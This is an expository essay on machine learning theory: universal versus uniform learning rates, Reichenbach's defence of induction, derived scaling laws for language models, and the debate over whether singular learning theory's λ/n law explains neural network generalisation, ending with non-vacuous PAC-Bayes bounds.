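| 1,000 | 18.4% | 184 | 18.4% |
| 10,000 | 45.2% | 1,839 | 184% |
| 1,000,000 | 49.95% | about 184,000 | 18,400% |

With a million inputs, the learner's error after a thousand examples is 0.4995, almost unchanged from its starting value. The exponential rate holds for this curve but becomes visible only after several hundred thousand examples. A better algorithm would not help, since the sample carries no information about the labels of unseen inputs.

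Someone who knows only that the rate is exponential, or only that it is 1/n with a constant that depends on the distribution, therefore cannot tell which row of the table applies. A universal rate gives no number at any particular n unless something else is known about the distribution. Some of that information may come from counting repeats in the sample, not from the rate. A thousand draws from a thousand inputs contain about 500 matching pairs, while a thousand draws from a million inputs contain half a pair on average, so a learner that sees almost no repeats has good reason to think that most inputs are still unseen.

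Bousquet and colleagues prove a formal version of this example. The inputs are divided into disjoint blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each rule in the class labels one block arbitrarily and everything else 0. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite. For any n, some block is so large that n examples cover almost none of it, so the worst-case risk never falls. Yet the class has an exponential universal rate. A learner that memorises its examples and predicts 0 on unseen inputs can err only on the finitely many inputs labelled 1, and each of those with positive probability eventually appears in the sample.

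### Only three universal rates are possible

In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet and colleagues proved that for noiseless labels and any class of at least three rules, the best universal rate is exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow. No class has an optimal rate of, say, 1/√n. Their definition requires the expected risk to be at most C·R(cn), where R is the rate function and the constants C and c may both depend on the distribution, so e^(−n) and e^(−n/1,000,000) count as the same rate.

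Every finite class has an exponential rate. If ε is the smallest nonzero risk of any rule in the class, the survival argument implies that the learner's rule has zero risk, except with probability at most |H|(1 − ε)^n. This result applies to the network with a million 16-bit parameters, provided some setting of the parameters labels everything correctly. But with ln|H| at 11.1 million and ε at 0.01, this bound drops below 1 only after about 1.1 billion examples, and ε could be far smaller than 0.01.

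Thresholds on the real line have a rate of 1/n. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sample confines the threshold to the gap between the largest input with label 0 and the smallest with label 1. This gap is typically about 2/n wide, and a learner that picks its midpoint has an expected risk of about 1/(2n). Schuurmans showed in 1997 that for every algorithm there is a distribution on which its risk falls no faster than 1/n.

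The class of all measurable functions, which in practice means every rule, has arbitrarily slow rates. Some algorithms converge to zero risk on every noiseless distribution. But for any such algorithm and any rate, however slow, there is a distribution on which the risk is above that rate at infinitely many n. The memoriser shows how this can happen. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares the same learner in two environments. Equally likely items produce an exponential curve, while items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do, produce a power law. If the i-th most common input has probability proportional to i^(−(1+β)), the probability of meeting an unseen input falls as n^(−β/(1+β)), which is 1/√n for β = 1 and n^(−1/11) for β = 0.1. No value of C makes C/n an upper bound for such a curve, and the curve falls more slowly as the distribution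 gets flatter.

A game distinguishes the three cases. An opponent names an input, either label is allowed, and the next input may depend on that label. If the game can go on for ever, with every sequence of labels staying consistent with some rule in the class at each stage, the class has an infinite Littlestone tree and its rate cannot be exponential. For real thresholds, the opponent can keep halving the interval that remains. For thresholds at whole numbers, the opponent cannot continue for ever, because a label of 1 at the number 100 leaves at most 100 candidates, so that class has an exponential rate. In a harder version, the opponent names a group of inputs each round, one more than in the round before, and every labelling of the group must remain possible. If this version can also go on for ever, the rate is arbitrarily slow.

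These are the best rates over all algorithms, and the algorithms that Bousquet and colleagues construct are nothing like ordinary training. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied a learner that returns an arbitrary rule that fits the sample. The possible rates are then exponential, 1/n, ln(n)/n and arbitrarily slow. The rate for whole-number thresholds worsens from exponential to 1/n. If every label is 0, a learner that must choose a threshold may put it just above the largest number seen, and it errs whenever a new number exceeds all n earlier ones, which happens with probability up to 1/(n + 1). For every class of infinite VC dimension, the guarantee for plain fitting is arbitrarily slow or worse. We can therefore infer little from a good universal rate for such a class about a network trained only to fit its data, unless the training procedure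 favours good rules among those that fit.

Sometimes part of the constant does not depend on the distribution. *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves* (Bousquet, Moran and colleagues, 2022) splits the best achievable risk into a term of order d/n, where d depends only on the class and never exceeds its VC dimension, and a term C·e^(−cn), where C and c depend on both the class and the distribution. When n is large enough, the exponential term is negligible and only the known d/n term matters, but how large n must be depends on c. For the memoriser, d is 0 and c is about 1/k, so the unknown exponential term is the entire error.

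### Fast curves under a slow envelope

A uniform bound can mislead in the opposite direction. If one input has probability 1 − p, a second has probability p, and the learner already knows the label of the more common one, its average error is ½p(1 − p)^n, which decreases exponentially in n for every fixed p. At sample size n, the error is largest when p = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 0.18/n. So the best uniform bound for this family is of order 1/n, although the error does not decrease at that rate for any single distribution in it.

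| Probability p of the rare input | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.74% | 0.0001% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 0.45% | 0.18% | 0.00002% |
| 0.1% | 0.050% | 0.045% | 0.018% |
| Worst p for each n | 1.75% | 0.18% | 0.018% |

The last row touches the curve of a different distribution in each column. Antos and Lugosi objected in the 1990s that the classical lower bounds likewise allow the bad distribution to change with n, whereas a practitioner keeps collecting data from one distribution. At p = 1% and n = 1,000, the uniform bound is about 850 times the true error.

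Not every class has such a large gap between the uniform bound and the error under a fixed distribution. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, Antos and Lugosi found that for any algorithm there is a fixed distribution under which the error is of order d/n for infinitely many n. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (ICML 2026) likewise finds that in two or more dimensions a linear classifier that fits its training data perfectly can have an error as large as the classical bounds allow. One cannot tell from a uniform bound alone whether the error under a fixed distribution falls much faster.

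### Noisy labels

With noisy labels, the aim is to bring the excess risk to zero, and the gap between uniform and universal rates widens. Suppose a learner must choose between "always junk" and "never junk", whose risks differ by Δ. If it goes with the majority of the sample, its expected excess risk is at most Δ·e^(−nΔ²/2). For any fixed Δ, this bound falls exponentially in n. Its maximum over all Δ is 0.61/√n, reached at Δ = 1/√n, where the two answers are barely distinguishable. At n = 1,000, the bound is 0.07% for Δ = 0.1, while the maximum over all Δ is 1.9%.

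Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, showed that there are exactly four optimal universal rates when the labels may be noisy. Finite classes keep the exponential rate. Infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree have the rate e^(−o(n)), which can be arbitrarily close to exponential but does not reach it. Classes on which the opponent wins the simpler game but not the harder one have the rate o(1/√n), so √n times the excess risk tends to zero on every distribution, but no faster rate holds on all of them. The remaining classes have arbitrarily slow rates.

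| Class | Uniform, noiseless | Universal, noiseless | Uniform, noisy | Universal, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1/n | e^(−n) | 1/√n | e^(−n) |
| Thresholds at whole numbers | 1/n | e^(−n) | 1/√n | e^(−o(n)) |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | 1/n | 1/√n | o(1/√n) |
| Separate blocks of every size | none | e^(−n) | none | e^(−o(n)) |
| All measurable functions | none | arbitrarily slow | none | arbitrarily slow |

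For a class such as the real thresholds, a theorem that guarantees 1/n excess risk under noise must assume something about the distribution, such as the Bernstein condition, even if its constant can vary with the distribution. For learners that minimise training error, Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found only three rates under noise, none of them 1/n: exponential for finite classes, o(1/√n) for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow or worse for the rest.

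In *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026) studied whether a single algorithm can have both kinds of guarantee for squared error and a list of M candidate predictors. Choosing the candidate with the lowest training error gives an exponential universal rate, but its worst-case excess risk is at least of order √(ln M/n). Averaging the candidates, with weights that take their disagreement into account, keeps the exponential rate and reduces the worst-case excess risk to order ln M/n. For countably infinite lists, they proved that no algorithm can achieve both the best universal rate and the best worst-case rate. They also note that the constants in an exponential universal rate "may, and must, depend on the distribution", so a more careful proof could not supply constants that hold for every distribution.

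### The older argument about convergence in the limit

Philosophers of science have argued over the same exchange of quantifiers for most of a century. Lin's *Convergence to the Truth* (2024) explains it with the question of whether all ravens are black. A method converges uniformly if there is a single number n such that, in every possible world, it gives the right answer from n observations onwards. No method can do this, because the first non-black raven may be number n + 1. A method converges pointwise if every possible world has such an n, which may differ from world to world. Answering "yes" until a non-black raven appears, and "no" afterwards, converges pointwise, provided that if non-black ravens exist, one is eventually observed.

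Hans Reichenbach used pointwise convergence to defend induction in 1938 and 1949. David Hume had argued that nobody can show without circularity that induction will succeed. Reichenbach accepted this and made a weaker claim, that induction succeeds if any method does. His "straight rule" estimates the long-run frequency by the frequency observed so far. If the long-run frequency exists, the rule must approach it, and if it does not exist, no method can find it. Schurz (2021), in *Reichenbach's best alternative account to the problem of induction*, recalls Reichenbach's example of a fisherman who does not know whether there are fish in the sea but still does better to take his net.

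The objection is that any finite record is compatible with any limit. If a sequence opens with a million heads and continues with tails forever, the straight rule estimates the limiting frequency of heads as 100% after a million observations, when it is actually 0%. The estimate will eventually correct itself, but the rule's user can never know that it has. Rudolf Carnap had already complained in 1945 that norms for the long run don't help in the short run, in which we all live. Cory Juhl raised the related difficulty that too many rules converge. A rule that adds 30 percentage points to the observed frequency for the first billion observations and then stops adding them is as good in the limit as Reichenbach's.

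Reichenbach tried to avoid this problem with a "practical limit", a frequency that the sequence comes close to within some chosen finite time. Schurz objects that another method might then find the value much earlier than the straight rule, which would be a real advantage. Lin's more principled answer is to demand the highest standard that a problem allows. In the raven problem, one can require stability as well as convergence, so that a method never abandons the right answer once it has it. This rules out ever betting against the pattern seen so far, from the first observation on. It constrains the short run, but it does not limit how far wrong the current answer may be.

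As I read this literature's standards, the best reply would hold at every n with an explicit constant, and Schurz offers such a reply.

His meta-inductive learner watches m other prediction methods and averages their forecasts, with weights that grow exponentially with past success. After n rounds, its average score falls short of the best method's by at most 1.78·√(ln m/n), for every possible sequence of events, i.i.d. or not. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a uniform bound, with ln m replacing the earlier ln|H|. It limits only the shortfall from the best available method, so if all ten methods are useless, their average may be useless too.

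Statistical learning theory avoids the objection differently, by assuming that the data are i.i.d. After 1,000 independent tosses of one coin, Hoeffding's inequality puts the observed frequency of heads within 4.3 percentage points of the true probability with 95% probability, whatever the coin's bias. A million heads followed by endless tails is still possible but extremely improbable. A universal rate also relies on the i.i.d. assumption, but its constant can depend on the distribution, so the short-run objection applies again.

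### Can measured learning curves supply the constant?

A practitioner can train the same model on samples of increasing size, measure each on held-out data, and plot the results. Bousquet and colleagues observe that this traces the curve for the actual distribution, whereas tracing the worst-case curve would require repeating the exercise over many distributions. If the points follow A·n^(−α), a fit gives both the constant A and the exponent α, but it may not hold beyond the largest sample.

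For language models, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent from the text itself. They use two measurements. The uncertainty about the next token (a word or piece of a word), given the t tokens before it, approaches its floor as t^(−γ). The correlation between tokens that are t places apart falls as t^(−β). In a corpus of N tokens, sampling noise in these correlations is of order 1/√N, so the model can detect a correlation only where t^(−β) exceeds that noise. This gives a usable context of about N^(1/(2β)) tokens. If the model quickly learns to use whatever context is detectable, the loss above its floor falls as

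N^(−γ/(2β)).

On TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Small transformers trained from scratch on each corpus followed the predictions well, with no parameter fitted to their learning curves. Both rates are much slower than 1/n, at which halving the excess loss takes twice as much text. Halving it takes about 42 times as much text at an exponent of 0.185 and about 136 times as much at 0.141.

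This is impressive evidence that the data determine the curve's exponent, but it doesn't give the constant. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that different architectures could share an exponent and still differ substantially in the constant. The usable context in the tests also reached only a few tens of tokens, and it is an open question whether the same mechanism governs models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts above 100,000. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond, so an exponent from the short range may not hold at longer range.

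Other theories have similar gaps. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) uses word-frequency statistics to derive limits on how fast the loss can improve, but it does not predict the exponents that practitioners measure. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derive exact laws for how a toy language model scales with its width, but not with the amount of data. They describe first-principles explanations as limited even in simple settings.

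A small change to the memoriser shows how extrapolation can fail. Let 100 common inputs share 99% of the probability and a million rare ones share the remaining 1%. Between 10 and 200 examples, the error falls from about 45% to 7%, and an exponential curve fits it closely. Extended to 5,000 examples, that curve predicts an error of almost zero. The true error is 0.5%, and stays near that level until the sample reaches tens of millions, because each rare input has a probability of one in a hundred million. The measured points were accurate but showed almost no sign of the plateau. Like the opening run of heads, a learning curve is a finite record, so extending it requires an assumption about the part of the distribution the sample has not reached.

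## The Bayesian rate λ/n and the dispute over what it explains

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, shows that the expected excess loss of Bayesian prediction is λ/n plus smaller terms. The constant λ, called the learning coefficient, depends on the model and the true distribution. It can be far smaller than the parameter count when many parameters are redundant. Some researchers have therefore offered this result as an explanation of why large neural networks generalise. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong examined that explanation in detail.

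### Prediction by averaging

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings w. Each setting assigns a probability to every possible example. After n examples, the learner reweights each setting in proportion to the probability that setting assigned to those examples, which gives the posterior. The learner predicts the next example by averaging the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. Its log loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the example that occurred.

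Suppose the learner predicts a coin's tosses and at first considers every bias equally likely. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the learner's expected excess log loss is about 1/(2n), or 0.0005 nats. A forecaster who put the chance of heads at 51.6% would have the same excess loss.

Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, gives the general law for the excess loss averaged over training samples. It is λ/n + o(1/n), where o(1/n) covers terms that become negligible compared with 1/n. In a regular model, different parameter settings give different distributions, and the loss curves upwards in every direction from a single best setting. Then λ = d/2 for d parameters, which for the coin gives 1/(2n). The excess loss for a single training sample is typically of order 1/n too, whereas the mean-field bound gave only 1/√n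 for the gap of one network.

### λ measures how fast the good settings thin out

Let K(w) be the excess log loss of setting w, and let v(ε) be the prior probability of all settings with K(w) ≤ ε. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, defines λ through the way this volume shrinks as ε approaches zero:

v(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. In a regular model, the good settings form an ellipsoid with semi-axes of order √ε, so their volume is of order ε^(d/2).

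A rough argument leads from this volume to the rate. After n examples, settings with K well above 1/n have lost almost all their weight. The remaining ones had a prior probability of about n^(−λ), so the learner gave the whole sample about n^(−λ) times the probability that the best setting gave it. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that setting's by about λ ln n. The next example adds λ ln(n + 1) − λ ln n to this excess, which is about λ/n. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects the same λ ln n to how far a model can be compressed.

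The model that predicts w₁w₂x plus Gaussian noise has a redundant parameter. When the true signal is zero, K(w) = (w₁w₂)² in suitable units. The best settings are those with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0, which form two lines that cross at the origin. With a uniform prior on the square [−1, 1]², the share of settings with K ≤ ε is √ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The table compares this share with the share for a regular loss on the same square.

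| ε | Share with (w₁w₂)² ≤ ε | Share with w₁² + w₂² ≤ ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 0.79% |
| 0.0001 | 5.6% | 0.0079% |
| 0.000001 | 0.79% | 0.000079% |

The redundant model has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, while the regular one has λ = 1. At n = 1,000 the leading terms are 0.0005 and 0.001 nats, so to leading order the second parameter of the redundant model adds nothing. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the next term of the expansion as −(m − 1)/(n ln n), which shrinks only logarithmically relative to the leading term. For the redundant model it is about −0.00014 nats at n = 1,000, more than a quarter of the leading term in magnitude, and at a million examples it is still about a seventh.

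Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, work out a larger case, a linear network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs. It has 26 parameters, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 13. The true function needs only one hidden unit. They examine three parameter settings that compute this function exactly. The local λ, which counts only settings near a given one, is 7 at two of them and 10.5 at the third, even though all three make identical predictions. As n grows, the posterior concentrates where the local λ is smallest, and the leading term is 7/n.

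In *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, Rao checks the theory on linear models for which the Bayesian probability of a sample has an exact formula at every n. The usual approximation, which adds ½ ln n for each parameter, overstates the total loss by (d/2 − λ) ln n. For the 26-parameter network, the overstatement would be about 41 nats at n = 1,000.

### What the theorem assumes

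Watanabe requires a bounded set of parameters and a loss that is analytic in them, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Networks with tanh activations meet the second requirement, but ReLU networks do not, because ReLU has a kink at zero.

He also assumes that, for any setting w near the best settings, the log-probability ratio between the best setting and w has a mean square that is at most a constant times its mean. This is the Bernstein condition with α = 1, applied to log loss. It holds automatically if some setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, or if the model is regular. If neither is true, the condition may fail, and then the loss may not follow the λ/n law. Neural networks trained on real data usually fall into this last case. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* calls them singular and non-realisable, and describes theoretical results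 for such models as scarce.

The rate λ/n also depends on averaging predictions over the posterior. If the learner predicts with a single setting drawn at random from the posterior, its expected excess loss is (λ + ν)/n to leading order. The singular fluctuation ν measures how much the settings in the posterior disagree about the training examples. In a regular model that contains the truth, λ and ν both equal d/2, so a single draw has twice the excess loss of the average. A learner that picks the setting with the best fit does worse than the Bayesian average in singular models, and Watanabe considers that method inappropriate for them. Redundant parameters can give a learner that only optimises more ways to fit noise, even though they help one that averages over them.

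### A fixed model and a growing sample

The theorem holds the model fixed while n tends to infinity, so a model with a million parameters will eventually have a billion examples. Over-parameterisation is defined here relative to n, so the model stops being over-parameterised long before the limit, although its redundancy does not depend on n. The theorem explains why redundant parameters add little to the generalisation error once data are plentiful, but it does not directly address a model with more capacity than its data can constrain. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, make the same objection to most existing results in the field.

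Two models from the first section show how far λ/n can be from the truth when n is too small.

The first is the table filter, with a separate junk probability for each of 2^20 word combinations. Suppose all combinations are equally common, one mark in ten is wrong, and the prior is uniform over each probability. The model is regular, so λ is 524,288, and at n = 1,000 the leading term is 524 nats. But the learner predicts 50% for every combination it has not seen, so its excess loss is only about 0.37 nats, and the formula is too high by a factor of 1,400.

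The second is a smooth version of the one-parameter sine rule, in which the label is 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.4 sin(ax). Its only parameter is a, so λ is 1/2, and at n = 1,000 the leading term is 0.0005 nats. If the inputs are a million suitably spaced, equally common numbers, a thousand labels give the learner almost no information about the labels of the other inputs, so it again predicts about 50% for nearly all of them. Averaged over the possible values of a, its excess loss is about 0.18 nats, roughly 350 times the leading term.

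Both models satisfy the theorem's conditions, and both will eventually follow λ/n. The second is more worrying for anyone who wants a guarantee, because its loss is large even though its λ is small. The exponent λ leaves out the constant c in the volume formula, and c is extremely small for the sine model because a must be correct to millions of binary digits before it predicts all the labels well. The learner needs enough data to determine those digits before its loss follows λ/n.

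Accuracy at a given n therefore has to be established separately. Wang and Yang prove bounds that hold at finite n for Gibbs posteriors, which weight each parameter setting by an exponential of its training error. Their bound contains an integral over the whole parameter space, so it depends on c as well as λ. For large n, the integral contributes about λ ln n, so the bound is of order λ ln(n)/n. They apply it to low-rank matrix completion and ReLU networks, and find it substantially tighter than bounds based on the size of the whole class. However, it bounds the average risk over the posterior, not the risk of a single network found by gradient descent.

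### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalise. His argument has three premises:

1. To understand how a learner generalises, one must understand its inductive bias, meaning which of the functions that fit the data it prefers.
2. The inductive bias of a Bayesian learner comes from its prior and from its parameter-function map, the rule that turns each parameter setting into a function.
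3. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both.

He reads the theorem as showing only that a learner does well relative to its built-in prior, which may or may not suit the problems people actually meet.

His example is a learner for polynomials of degree four with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

If the only observation is f(1) = 1, the constant function 1 seems the simplest guess. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more parameters can vary freely around it, and that this learner therefore favours x⁴ over the simpler constant function.

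Skalse's general point stands, although the details of this example aren't quite right. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, whether it is one parameter or a product of several, so both functions have λ = 5/2. They differ in multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so x⁴ is favoured only by a power of a logarithm. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on the theory, replied that he wasn't sure which function had the lower λ, but granted that some model would behave as Skalse described. One such model is ax⁴ + b³. A wide range of values of b keeps b³ close to zero, so λ is 2/3 for x⁴ and 1 for the constant function.

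Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected to the third premise. He pointed out that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the parameter-function map together, and that Skalse's own example works only because λ changes with the map. He considers λ/n a satisfying answer for Bayesian learning, comparable to what the VC dimension provides for classification, but for the average case as well as the worst. He conceded that practitioners mostly use gradient descent and care about finite samples, which the theorem doesn't address.

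Forré is right that the theory accounts for the map, but Skalse's conclusion still follows from a weaker premise. The theorem takes λ as an input and does not imply that λ is small when the model is a neural network and the data are photographs or text.

Murfet separated two questions that people often conflate: how an over-parameterised model can generalise at all, when the classical criteria penalise every parameter, and why neural networks, among all such models, do so in practice. He thought the theory came close to settling the first, but still left open whether the limit of infinite data is appropriate, how Bayesian error relates to the test error of a trained network, and whether the variance condition holds in the cases of interest. He considered the existing results far from an answer to the second. He said the theory reduces that question to why λ, ν and the loss of the best setting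 are low for neural networks on natural data, which he could not explain.

Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. He had never found the first question very mysterious, since an ideal Bayesian would give some prior weight to every computable model. He and Murfet also agreed on the mathematics, and disagreed only about how much the reduction is worth. It seems worth less in the over-parameterised range than Murfet's wording suggests. In the sine model, λ, ν and the excess loss of the best setting are all as low as one could want, but the learner still predicts badly at n = 1,000.

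Other commenters tried to explain why a low λ should lead to a sensible guess. One considered a network of width four learning from data that a network of width three generates. The spare neuron can then vary in many ways without changing the function, so λ is lower than it would be if the true function needed all four neurons. Skalse answered that this assumes small networks describe the world well, which is close to assuming what needs explaining. He accepted that his polynomial was artificial and that, in neural networks, a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity. But the theorem does not prove that correlation, so it has to be assumed separately.

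### Models that are only nearly singular

Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, raised a different objection, which applies even to a perfect Bayesian learner. λ depends on exact degeneracy, which a tiny perturbation can destroy. For example, if K(b) = (b³)², then λ = 1/6. If the target is 0.001 instead of zero, so that K(b) = (b³ − 0.001)², then λ = 1/2. Yet at n = 1,000 the learner can't distinguish the two targets, and its excess loss is close to 1/(6n) in both cases. For the second target, the excess loss gets close to 1/(2n) only when n is well above a million.

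Large networks contain many such approximations, and Vaintrob argues that in the worst case the sample needed for the limit to apply grows exponentially with the number of parameters. He gives two examples where he thinks the singular prediction fails. In one, a network learns addition modulo a fixed number. A theory based on the distribution of its neurons correctly predicts its Bayesian behaviour, with a coefficient that is generally irrational, whereas λ is always rational. The other is a simplified model of low-rank adaptation, a method that usually adds a trainable product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. In the simplified model, the product has to approximate the large matrix itself. The singular values of the large matrix, which measure how strongly it acts in each direction, decrease gradually, following a power law. They therefore lack the clear gap that the singular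 theory needs between values that matter and values that are exactly zero.

Murfet had already called the validity of the limit an empirical question in the 2023 exchange. He reported that the formula for total loss worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in a toy network, and left open whether it would for large language models. Vaintrob acknowledges that his worst case does not rule this out. Using λ/n for a particular network therefore requires testing it on that network or on similar ones.

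### Measured values of λ

Researchers can calculate λ exactly only for small models, so they estimate the local λ by sampling. They start at the trained weights and run gradient descent with added noise, tuned so that it should visit nearby weights in proportion to their probability under a flattened posterior. According to the theory, the total training loss will then exceed its minimum by about λ ln n on average.

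*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) reports estimates of λ of 32 for a language model with one million parameters, 76 for one with 15 million and 39 for one with 33 million. For three image classifiers, the estimates are between 72 and 160. Half the parameter count of the largest language model is 16.5 million, far larger than any of these estimates. With n = 60,000, a λ of 39 would give a leading term of 0.0007 nats, whereas half the parameter count would give 275 nats.

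Still, such estimates may not equal the λ in the theorem. Vaintrob says that in the regimes of interest they do not level off as the theory predicts. A short sampling run may also miss some directions, which would make the estimate too low. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes λ as likely to be a useful measure of geometry outside the Bayesian setting, but states that it is unknown whether its connection with generalisation still holds there.

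Muta and Imaizumi have since proved a connection that does not require Bayesian learning. For any network close enough to a global minimum of the population risk, the risk exceeds the training error by at most

96 · √(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η,

with a probability that depends on η. B is an upper limit on the loss, L and C are constants of the problem, and δ is the radius of the neighbourhood. With λ = 39 and L = B = 1, the first term alone is about 3.5 at n = 60,000 and falls below 1 only after roughly 720,000 examples. The rate is √(λ/n) instead of λ/n, and the term Cδ² does not shrink with n at all. The proof also requires an analytic loss. In small networks with a smooth activation, the estimated λ roughly matched a related prediction about the curvature of the loss, but in ReLU networks the results did not clearly support it.

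### Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that full Bayesian inference takes too much computation for large networks. Even to test his results on a network with 18 parameters and 200 training examples, Watanabe ran more than a million sampling steps for each training set. The practical relevance of λ/n therefore depends on how closely gradient descent approximates the posterior.

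Skalse, the critic, was not very concerned about the difference between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling. He regards the two as empirically similar, and his own explanation of generalisation relies on that similarity. Murfet thought the difference was larger. In a 2024 interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he said that no rigorous argument yet leads from Bayesian learning to training by gradient descent. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) likewise warns that the weights gradient descent finds may not be the most probable under the posterior.

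Hennick and De Baerdemacker offer the most direct evidence of a resemblance between gradient descent's solutions and the Bayesian posterior. They model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, in which regions with many good settings slow the weights down. If the process reaches a steady state, their theory predicts a tempered posterior (one sharper or flatter than the true posterior), with an adjustment for how easily training can reach each region. They trained many identical small networks on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents and sorted the solutions into clusters. Gradient descent's solutions fell in one cluster more often than the posterior predicted. After the theoretical correction, the two distributions almost coincided, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

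The agreement is encouraging but limited. The correction depends on a length scale that the researchers chose because it made the theory match the trained networks. They approximated the posterior with noisy gradient descent, so the test compared two related algorithms. Their theory also does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which are used to train most large models.

Even if training matched a tempered posterior exactly, the rate would not generally be λ/n. If β is the factor by which the posterior is sharpened, Watanabe's constant for the averaged prediction becomes (λ − ν)/β + ν, which equals λ only when β = 1 or λ = ν. Ordinary training also produces one network rather than an average over many, so its excess loss would include a further contribution from ν, which is unknown for large networks. Levine lists the relation between gradient descent and the Bayesian theory as an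 open problem and proposes starting with deep linear networks, where both can be calculated explicitly.

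## When a bound is informative

Watanabe's λ/n law gives a usable number for a large network only if we know λ and the sample size beyond which the law is accurate, and we usually know neither. Other theorems have slower rates but contain only quantities that we can compute. Researchers have evaluated such theorems for heavily over-parameterised networks since 2017, and by 2026 they had done so for language models with billions of parameters. How useful the resulting numbers are depends on whether the bound is valid, non-vacuous, tight and explanatory, four properties that people often confuse.

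### From valid to explanatory

A bound is valid if the assumptions of its proof hold and the user has computed every term as the proof requires. Many published calculations fail the second condition because they replace a quantity that nobody can compute with an estimate. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, tested an older bound of this kind on a toy problem with two crescents of points. The computed value repeatedly fell below the true generalisation gap, so it was not an upper bound.

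A valid bound can be vacuous. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified 5.84% of the test images, but a bound based on the size of its weights gave an upper limit of 3.8 × 10²¹% on its error rate.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, call any bound below 1 "non-vacuous". They trained networks with up to 262,144 hidden neurons to tell handwritten ones from sevens, using 13,007 images. A coin flip gets only half of these images wrong, so a bound between 0.5 and 1 is vacuous in the sense used here. A bound below 1 is still real progress for the largest network, which has about 268 million weights in its hidden layer, because several earlier bounds grow with the square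 root of the width.

A non-vacuous bound can be far from tight. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for an instruction that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech. The selected prompt, "Is this hate speech?", gave the wrong answer on 11.2% of test comments. Their bound on the error, at 90% confidence, was 46.8%, which is about four times the measured error and slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

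A bound is explanatory if it depends on a property that distinguishes models that generalise from those that don't, and that accounts for the difference. A tight bound may not do this. Testing on fresh data gives a tight bound for almost any model and ranks models reliably, but it does not explain the ranking. An explanatory bound also does not have to be tight. Multiplying a good bound by a million would make it vacuous, but it would still rank the models correctly.

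### PAC-Bayes bounds

Most non-vacuous bounds for large networks come from PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The user first fixes a prior P, a probability distribution over models, without looking at the training sample. Training then produces a second distribution Q, called the posterior, although it need not come from Bayes' rule. The bound limits the average risk of models drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

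kl(training error of Q ‖ risk of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

The left side is the relative entropy between two error rates from the first section. KL(Q‖P) is the penalty for moving away from the prior.

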